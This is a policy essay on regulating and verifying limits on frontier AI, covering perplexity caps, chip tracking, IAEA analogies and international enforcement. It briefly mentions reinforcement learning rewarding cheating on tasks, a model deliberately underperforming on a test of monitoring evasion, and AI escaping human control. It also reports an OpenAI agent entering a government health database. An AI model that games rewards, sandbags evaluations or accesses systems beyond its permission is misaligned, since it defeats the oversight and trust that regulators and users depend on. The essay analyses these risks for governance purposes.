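Perplexity has some advantages. Most exams stop being hard for models within a year or two, but models can keep getting better at prediction. A perplexity limit also would not need lowering as training becomes more efficient, as a compute cap does, because perplexity measures the result of training rather than the input. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for setting limits, in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

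But a capable model is not necessarily dangerous. Two models with the same perplexity can have very different safeguards, and one company may publish its model's weights while the other protects them. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, who says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Without such predictions, a limit based on perplexity might block harmless models or allow dangerous ones.

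### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. His paper *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

Loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers and can add a great deal of ability that the loss does not capture. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. The Japanese site oaoage gives the figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

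| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four, yet it is less capable than o1 and o3. OpenAI's own curve supports Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz notes that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would probably have allowed GPT-5.2. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would work poorly once developers relied on other methods.

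Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the score by changing how they organise training or format the test. The results also depend on how a model divides text. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another splits the same word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, though both models gave the word the same overall probability. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's and that OpenAI staff consider this easy to correct. The staff are probably right, since a regulator could calculate the score per character. It would be harder to stop a company from deliberately making its model slightly worse on the test text.

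The third objection is that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which can include cheating on the task. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), so capability might jump as soon as the limit ended.

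Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a cap would miss. Open reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best open models did overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and companies under a cap would have more reason than these developers had to improve the later stages of training.

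Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two measure danger much more directly than perplexity does, but a model that recognises a test of evasion might do badly on purpose. A capability index also has no natural unit. As *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* explains, it resembles IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not the same gain as going from 115 to 130. A regulator therefore could not assume that the next ten points would add as much risk as the last ten.

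### Regulating with poor measurements

Drug regulators face a milder form of the same problem. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 under the 3/n rule. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 will often appear only after approval. Regulators therefore approve drugs on incomplete evidence, collect reports from doctors, order further studies and keep the power to withdraw a drug from the market.

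Staged release could show a regulator how an AI model performs in real work before its general release. If 1,000 vetted users each held 300 conversations with the model, the regulator would have 300,000 results. These would be more representative of real use than an examiner's questions, but they would contain few attacks, and the failure count would be meaningful only if someone noticed every failure.

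Follow-up is often poor once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power drops significantly once a drug reaches the market, though the agency can still order recalls. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug against premature birth, on condition that its maker ran another trial. By 2019 that trial had failed to show a benefit, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023.

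An AI regulator could avoid some of this by making each approval expire. A developer would have to hand over its monitoring results and show that it had dealt with any failures before it could keep its existing users or reach more. A model could be recalled faster than a drug as long as its weights stay private, so a regulator should ask for the most evidence before a developer publishes them.

To guard against harms that would be catastrophic the first time they occurred, regulators would have to fall back on compute thresholds, mock attacks and limits on what a model may do by itself. They would have to accept that these measures will hold back some safe models and miss some dangerous ones.

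## Whether compliance could be verified

A compute threshold is a poor measure of danger, but it gives inspectors something physical to count. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector can count centrifuges without being as skilled as the engineers who run them, but must be about as capable as an AI model to check what it can do. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) work with limits on training compute for a similar reason. An ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case for each system, but they think AI safety is too poorly understood for anyone to discuss how to check that.

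The IAEA calls a state's declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI. Inspectors with access to a data centre can check whether its owner's declaration is correct, but to check whether it is complete, they have to find out about undeclared sites.

### Krawec's study of 24 IAEA tools

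In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) listed 24 tools that IAEA staff use in their roughly annual evaluation of each state's nuclear programme, and looked for an equivalent of each for model development and for compute. The IAEA's information comes from the state's own reports, from inspectors, and from other sources such as news, databases and tips from other governments. Krawec assessed how complex each equivalent would be, whether it would need several governments, who would be willing and able to use it, and whether they could start within a year. Critics often reject an "IAEA for AI" because nuclear technology and AI differ so much overall, but Krawec compared individual tools and took no position on whether to create such an agency.

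The most promising tools work without measuring nuclear material. Krawec discusses three in detail and rates the Open Source Information System highest. Twice a day, this database collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts that match keywords about nuclear fuel. It tags each item by country, facility and stage of the fuel cycle, and analysts confirm or discard it. An AI version could collect model releases, patents and information about chip shipments. A research group could build one without permission from any government or company.

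Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for instance about shipments of uranium ore concentrate, and can report monthly instead of yearly. AI developers do something similar when they publish system cards, and could add incident reports and detailed red-teaming results. But developers choose what to disclose, so inspectors would still have to check their reports against other evidence.

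The physical inventory listing gets a low rating. A nuclear plant's operator lists all its material by type, quantity, form and exact location. A data centre could likewise list its chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment, and submit the list confidentially. This would not be hard technically, but no international body has the authority to demand it.

The IAEA uses these inventories in its material balance evaluation, which calculates whether any material is missing. Chips suit this kind of accounting well because they are separate objects with serial numbers, so nobody could blame a missing chip on measurement error. But a perfect balance would show only that the chips were still there. It would not reveal that they had trained a forbidden model, because training, unlike diverting uranium to a bomb, removes nothing from the inventory.

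Krawec also suggests research on satellite radar and thermal images, which might help estimate a data centre's energy use. Surface swabs have no equivalent for AI, because training leaves no telltale particles.

The ratings show how easily someone could start using a tool, but give little indication of how much it would prove. A public database is easy to build because it needs nobody's consent, but it contains only what people have made public. Krawec's argument for combining tools, as the IAEA does, is stronger. A developer's statement about its computing would then have to match shipping records and satellite images of its cooling equipment.

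### Baker's case for watching chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines whether limits on AI training would be harder to verify than existing nuclear agreements. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI. The study covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system has no known major failure. The nuclear test detection network, for example, picked up all six known North Korean tests.

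The IAEA's earlier, weaker safeguards were designed around declared plants and missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Negotiators had left this gap partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find such sites, and partly because they thought most states could not build a complete fuel cycle. The stronger safeguards that followed have had few real tests, and they often leave open whether a state has undeclared nuclear activity. In 2021 the agency was still evaluating this question for 60 of the 132 states with the Additional Protocol in force.

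For AI, Baker expects objections about secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedents, but argues that preparation could make these problems no harder than those states handled in the nuclear case. To protect secrets, inspectors would check a mechanism built into the chips, such as a tamper-evident activity log, instead of reading a company's code. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors similarly counted the warheads on each other's missiles through soft covers that hid the warheads' design. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what states accept for nuclear safeguards, as long as the rules cover only very large training runs in data centres.

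Baker's optimism depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on states setting up a limited system early, with powers they could extend later. Neither task is complete. Baker also assumes that the AI in question needs thousands of specialised chips, which is true of training frontier models but not of running a finished one.

### Where chips and uranium differ

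Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, find the comparison between training AI models and enriching uranium encouraging but inexact. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing, and the material it processes is data. The IAEA can measure the enriched uranium a centrifuge produces, but an AI inspector has no comparable way to measure a chip's output.

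Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder for customs officers to detect than nuclear material. A capable model has more uses than enriched uranium, so its owner's purpose is harder to guess. Sastry and colleagues warn that inspections to count chips might reveal other secrets. They judged that, with the techniques of 2024, monitoring the work done on the chips was probably too intrusive for an international agreement.

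The release of model weights is another significant limit of the comparison with nuclear weapons. Someone who knows how a bomb works still needs the nuclear material, but someone who downloads a model's weights can skip the expensive training. Controls on compute may therefore do more to delay the spread of a capability than to prevent it, and governments would have to use the delay to prepare.

### How many chips a forbidden run would need

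IAEA inspectors look for the loss of enough material for a first bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. For an AI treaty that banned training runs of 10^26 operations or more, the corresponding quantity would be a number of chips running for a certain time:

N = C / (r × t)

N is the number of chips, C the number of operations, r the useful operations each chip performs per second, and t the length of the run in seconds. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, the run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. Finishing in 90 days would require about 32,000 chips. With 1,000 chips, the run would take about eight years, and the model would be badly out of date by the end.

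Satellites could detect a cluster of 32,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that they reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and this cluster would draw roughly 32 megawatts. But it would contain only about one in every 630 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that the paper estimates exist worldwide.

Inspectors would also need to visit while a run was under way. Monthly visits would give them about three chances to notice a 90-day run, but with 100,000 chips the same run would take only 29 days and could start and finish between two visits. Counting the chips at such a site would not reveal the run if the owner had declared them all, so inspectors would need continuous information about how the chips were being used.

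### How the margin shrinks

The margin shrinks as training becomes more efficient. The 2024 estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the 32,000-chip run with 4,000 chips after two years and with 1,000 after 40 months. The power needed would fall below the satellites' 10 megawatts in a little over a year. Better chips would speed this up. Gomes cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40 percent a year. Together, the two trends would reduce the power needed from 32 megawatts to about 2 within two years.

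A treaty could leave its limit at 10^26 operations, which would keep forbidden training runs large and visible, but the limit would no longer cover the abilities that states had meant to restrict. If states lowered it to keep covering those abilities, as Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend, inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail before the other parts of a verification system. Inspectors can monitor each chip in a known building whatever the limit is, but a small data centre looks like many other buildings.

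Developers also spread training over several sites, often because no single site has enough power. Four sites with 8,000 chips each would together equal the cluster in the example, but each would draw only about 8 megawatts. A register of every chip's owner would let inspectors add up the total, which satellite images of separate buildings do not show.

Newer training methods make the total harder to interpret. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers for the training program to score, which can look much like answering customers to an outside monitor. A limit that counted only pretraining would miss this stage. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that it claimed rivalled leading systems at a fraction of the cost. Gomes points out that DeepSeek developed R1 under severe restrictions on its access to chips.

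Copying a finished model requires no training, so the margin disappears. The price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 also fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to AI Index figures cited by Gomes. An inspector looking for large clusters will miss a copy on a single server.

### Where the chips are

New chips are the easiest to track because so few factories make them. For example, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and stop production if tracking failed.

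The chips already in use are the larger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the company that owns them, but it has matched only 15 percent of them to specific buildings. Of the 4.5 million not traced to a company, about 1.1 million are attributed to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and 1 percent of those would be enough for the 32,000-chip cluster. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with access to sales records and intelligence should do considerably better.

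Governments have had some practice tracking chips under American export controls, with poor results so far. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged smuggling into China, after long denying it. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

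Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang also told senators that Nvidia cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain.

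Jensen Huang would not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers the number of diverted chips the most important fact for the hearings to establish, but nobody has established it. McGuire also notes that Megaspeed had no customers and only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, shortly after Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. Comparing its finances with its later orders would have given an inspector good reason to ask questions.

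In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a smuggling case involving $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips if each cost roughly $30,000. Together, they would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations. After two more years of algorithmic progress at the rate above, they could train an equally capable model in about ten weeks, so smuggling on this scale, which matters little today, could matter later.

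### Checking where a chip is

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, assess ten methods that governments or companies could introduce within about a year to check on exported chips. They rate on-site inspection as highly effective but costly and intrusive. Inspectors compare serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the export records, so they need an accurate list of what the site should contain. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that men linked to the server maker Super Micro had deceived inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm the identity of the people who receive them, check that the equipment works and examine its labels.

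A cheaper method uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends a request, the chip signs its reply, and the delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them:

distance ≤ (signal speed × delay) / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and so cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is less informative, since the network may be busy, but repeated slow replies would justify a visit. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, and as not invasive because it reveals nothing about the chip's work. It needs no new chips, since current ones can sign such replies, but inspectors learn little from it while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse.

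A location check cannot show who is using a chip. At the Huang hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips over the internet in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could be at the locations declared in their export papers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing each cloud company provides to each customer, which they expect to be moderately effective. In November the US government barred China from renting large quantities of the chips it may not buy, so such audits could now be used to check compliance with that rule.

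The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested a 2027 budget of $450 million for the bureau, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect that to be enough. They want exporters and accredited private auditors to do much of the checking, but no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

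### Which agreements inspectors could check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts methods by whether they require little or no access to the country under suspicion, that country's permission, or rules about the hardware itself. The table applies this idea to particular promises states might make.

| Promise | What inspectors would examine | Could they check it? |
|---|---|---|
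| To declare every large data centre | Satellite images, power use, building permits | Now, for sites above about 10 megawatts |
| To report the chips at a declared site accurately | Serial numbers and inventory records | Now, if they are allowed in |
| To send new AI chips only to registered sites | Factory and shipping records, replies from chips | Largely with existing technology, once chip makers take part |
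| To shut down declared AI data centres | Power supply and switched-off equipment | Now, if they are allowed in |
| To stay below a training limit while other work continues | Activity logs on chips, repeats of declared work | Only with new hardware or monitoring equipment |
| To train models with agreed safety measures | Secure records of how the developer trained the model | Only with new hardware and more research |
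| To keep small clusters below a limit | Tips, purchases and building records | Probably not reliably |
| Not to misuse or modify published models | Ordinary computers anywhere | Probably not |
| Not to build a model with a certain dangerous ability | The model's behaviour in tests | Probably not, since a clean test does not prove the ability is absent |

A complete shutdown is easier to verify than a limit, because inspectors can see that a building has no power without knowing anything about its software. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the last resort for any site where monitoring leaves doubts. Shutdown is also by far the most expensive commitment to keep. States might more readily accept monitoring that could distinguish permitted from forbidden work, because the owner could then continue the permitted work.

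Engineers have proposed several ways to verify compliance. An inspector could repeat a small part of a declared training run to see whether the results match the chips' activity logs. External devices could measure a cluster's power use and network traffic without reading its data. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether external devices could cover every chip that lacks built-in security, and their analysis excludes consumer graphics cards.

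Inspectors can count military drones, but an update can change the AI software they carry, and few armies would let a rival examine the code. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable approaches for some international agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons.

States could test verification methods before they agree on any limit. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether their instruments could verify compliance with a limit on the size of underground tests. The two governments had signed the treaty with that limit in 1974, but it took effect only in 1990, after the experiment and the new verification rules that followed. Sastry and colleagues suggest similar trials for compute. In a modest first trial, two governments could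 each count the chips at one of the other's commercial data centres and compare the result with the owner's records.

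## Whether states and companies would comply, and who would decide

An inspector who finds an undeclared data centre can only report it. Someone with power over the owner has to close it, and the owner may be a government. The IAEA and the OPCW have faced this problem for decades, so their record is the best available guide to how an AI agency would fare. A control regime must also seem fair enough that the countries and companies it restricts will join and stay.

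### What happened when members broke the rules

Wasil and colleagues compared five security arrangements and looked at how members had broken each one. Wasil later wrote separately about Iran, Syria and Russia. The table updates their cases.

| Case | What came to light | How long it took | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, nuclear safeguards | An exiled opposition group exposed a secret nuclear programme in 2002 | More than four years from exposure to the first UN sanctions | A deal in 2015, American withdrawal in 2018, bombing in 2025 |
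| Syria, chemical weapons | The government kept using chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013 | About four years from a series of attacks in 2017 to suspension | Syria lost its voting rights; Russia blocked stronger action at the UN |
| Russia, chemical weapons | The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian troops had used them in Ukraine | The OPCW has not established who was responsible | American sanctions |
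| Russia, New START | Russia halted inspections in August 2022 | Five months until the United States declared a violation | Russia suspended its participation; the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Russia, Wassenaar Arrangement | Russia obstructed updates to the export control lists | Other members could see it at once | They introduced controls outside the arrangement |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | A secret programme employed more than 50,000 people | 16 years until the first defector revealed it in 1989 | No formal penalty |

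Inspectors visited the sites in Iran within about six months of their exposure, so they were not the main cause of delay. The IAEA's Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 2006, after talks with three European governments had failed.

Enforcement worked best when the great powers agreed. In 2013 the United States threatened to bomb Syria over a nerve gas attack. Russia persuaded Syria, its ally, to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and within a year Syria had shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals under OPCW supervision. When investigators later blamed Syria for new attacks, Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria. An AI agency that relied on the Council would face the same problem, because the United States and China can both veto sanctions against themselves.

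A treaty can make inspections hard to block, but governments may still be unwilling to request them. Any OPCW member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and the organisation's 41-member council can stop it only with a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. No member has ever demanded one, presumably because an accusation damages relations and invites a counter-accusation. An AI agency should probably let its own staff start such inspections, so that no government has to accuse another.

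Consensus rules have also caused deadlock. The Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure for expelling Russia, and any member can block a change to its control lists. Wasil and colleagues note that treaties between two countries avoid this problem but can collapse when relations worsen. Russia suspended New START citing Western support for Ukraine, a reason unrelated to how the treaty worked. A dispute over Taiwan could similarly lead the United States or China to suspend an AI treaty between them.

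### What Brundage learned from Iran

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* in June 2025, during the bombing of Iran. He supports such an agency and thinks it would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality. In Iran, the IAEA largely had access to nuclear sites and a reputation for neutrality, and few people doubted its main findings, but this did not prevent a war.

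Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched, but they could not establish whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. The American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about that. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem and expects AI to have its own version. An agency might keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the thousand largest. It might also miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research.

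Brundage also borrows the idea of breakout time, which is how long a state would need to build a bomb once it decided to. The 2015 deal tried to keep Iran about a year away, so that other governments would have time to react. Their reaction comes in time only if:

D + R < B

D is the time needed to detect the violation, R is the time governments need to agree on a response and carry it out, and B is the breakout time. Brundage thinks the breakout time for AI might be months, but could be hours or even seconds for some important changes. A large developer could finish a forbidden training run within a month, whereas governments took years to agree on sanctions against Iran.

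Governments can shorten R by settling the response in advance. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal did this with a "snapback" clause. If any of several participants reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China declared the move invalid. Countries that make chips and chip-making machines could adopt a similar rule for AI, stopping exports automatically when the agency reported a breach. The rule would work only if all of them obeyed it, and it would do little against a country that already had enough chips.

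Events since June 2025 support Brundage's view that an agency is not enough. In July 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and accused it of having helped to justify the attacks. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the "stalled war in Iran". Brundage thinks it plausible that the 2015 deal would have prevented the 2025 crisis if it had survived. If so, the governments that abandoned or broke the deal were more at fault than the inspectors.

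Some states may conclude that it is dangerous to list their large data centres, because the list would help not only inspectors but also anyone who wanted to bomb the centres.

### Why rivals accepted limits in 1968 but not in 1946

The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to forgo a weapon that only the United States had. By the time states signed the NPT in 1968, each superpower could destroy the other, and both feared that more countries would get the bomb. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s, and China tested one the following year. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals agree to restraint only once each is vulnerable to the other.

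The history fits this argument fairly well. In 1968 the superpowers mainly asked other countries to give something up. They did not limit their own long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But this is only one pair of rivals, and vulnerability alone was not enough, since both sides had been vulnerable for years before they agreed to those limits.

The United States and China are only partly in that position. Each can disrupt the other's supplies. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips, and during the 2025 trade war China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the two governments are still working on American concerns about the supply of rare earths. Both countries also have hospitals and power grids that AI-assisted hackers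 could attack. However, the United States has far more computing power for AI, so its leaders may think they can win a race, and Chinese leaders may fear that a limit would make their disadvantage permanent.

The two countries could also be threatened by their own AI systems if these escaped human control, whereas a nuclear weapon doesn't usually threaten the country that built it. Suppose a government thinks that losing control would be nine times as bad as winning the race would be good. Racing is then a bad bet if the chance of losing control exceeds 10 percent, even if the rival's intentions are peaceful. Stopping alone might not help, since the rival's system could escape too, but both governments would want an agreement and neither would gain by cheating. This holds only if both believe the danger is that high. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity,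 while Xi has said that AI must develop under human control.

In September, the United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to both governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Economic officials had previously discussed exchanging early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

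The obvious precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments and five years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A hotline can stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, but it does not limit what either country builds.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would restrain each other without an agreement. They would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project with cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to get far ahead. The scheme needs no inspectors or Security Council vote, which is an advantage given the enforcement record.

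Iran's experience suggests that sabotage mostly delays a programme. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium, partly in a plant it had built inside a mountain. States or companies might also move threatened data centres underground, where inspectors would find them harder to monitor. Unlike Iran, the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so an attack on either country's data centres could start a far worse war.

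The threat may be more useful as a reason to negotiate. If each country could reliably cripple the other's data centres, they would have the mutual vulnerability that Boudreaux and colleagues think an agreement requires.

### What would make companies comply

Companies usually obey a government that can hurt them, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two models in June 2026. Fines are less persuasive when they are small. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if:

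p × F > G

where p is the chance that a regulator catches and fines it, F is the fine, and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. California's law on frontier AI sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. A developer with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, so it would earn back the maximum fine in about 15 minutes. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, which is about 11 days' revenue. A regulator that can keep a model off the market has more leverage than either, since the company would lose revenue every day until it complied.

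Companies have also made promises jointly with governments. Ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, along with the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publication of non-sensitive findings, and strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent outside evaluation.

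This goes further than asking companies to write their own rules. But the first signatories did not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. None of the six countries is home to OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, so the authorities there would have to rely on controlling access to their markets.

### Two classes of states

The most common complaint about the NPT is that it divides the world into five countries that may have nuclear weapons and everyone else. India, which never signed, has called this "nuclear apartheid". The treaty's defenders reply that countries without the bomb are also safer if their neighbours don't have it, and that the five promised to work towards disarmament. Many governments have lost patience with that promise. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

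A similar division for AI would be harder to justify. Unlike a warhead, a frontier model can make a country richer every year and help it build the next model. If only the United States and China could train such models, other countries would carry some of the risk of an accident and pay to use the models. The arrangement might still be defensible if it were temporary, if the leading countries accepted inspection themselves, and if everyone else got a guaranteed share of the benefits. The NPT met none of these conditions fully, and states made it permanent in 1995.

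Poorer countries have started to say what they want from an AI regime. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

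These pools can coexist with limits on the largest training runs. A thousand advanced chips could serve many hospitals and universities but would be far too few to train a frontier model in a useful amount of time. An agency could supply a few thousand chips to a region and still notice an attempt to train a frontier model if it checked how people used them.

### Who may speak for humanity

Three of the four outside speakers who briefed the UN Security Council on AI on 23 September run AI companies: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) had reported that two Chinese companies would also speak, but Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting does not list them among the invited speakers.

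Governments have good reason to listen to people who know how the models behave. But companies may leave out risks that they themselves pose. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. Amodei named the first two.

International bodies differ in how much influence they give industry. Governments that join the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty of 2003 must protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. In the International Labour Organization, each country sends four delegates, two from government, one from employers and one from workers, and each can vote independently. The tobacco rule suits an industry whose product governments want people to stop using. The labour model may suit AI better, because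 it would give the people AI companies affect as many votes as the companies. Someone would still have to decide who represents groups such as translators or teenage chatbot users.

States don't represent humanity very evenly either. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. In the Security Council, five countries have a permanent seat and a veto, and none of them is in Africa or Latin America. Guterres argues that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). By that argument, every country should have a voice if the danger includes human extinction.

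An equal vote for every country could produce limits that the leading powers ignore. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, offers a compromise. Tightening limits on chemicals it already controls requires the votes of two-thirds of its members, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest, and the decision binds all members. An AI agency could require separate majorities of the countries with frontier developers and of all other countries. But with only two leading powers in the first group, each would in effect have a veto.

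### The UN process

The UN has two new bodies for AI, neither of which can give orders to states or companies. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a place to discuss it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. On the opening day, the panel presented a preliminary report in which it warned that safeguards were falling behind AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

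Governments' interest in AI has grown quickly. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speeches in the UN General Debate in September mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

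The major powers disagreed widely at the meeting. France wanted common rules and a global mechanism within the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls. China's ambassador called for cooperation and for giving development and security equal weight.

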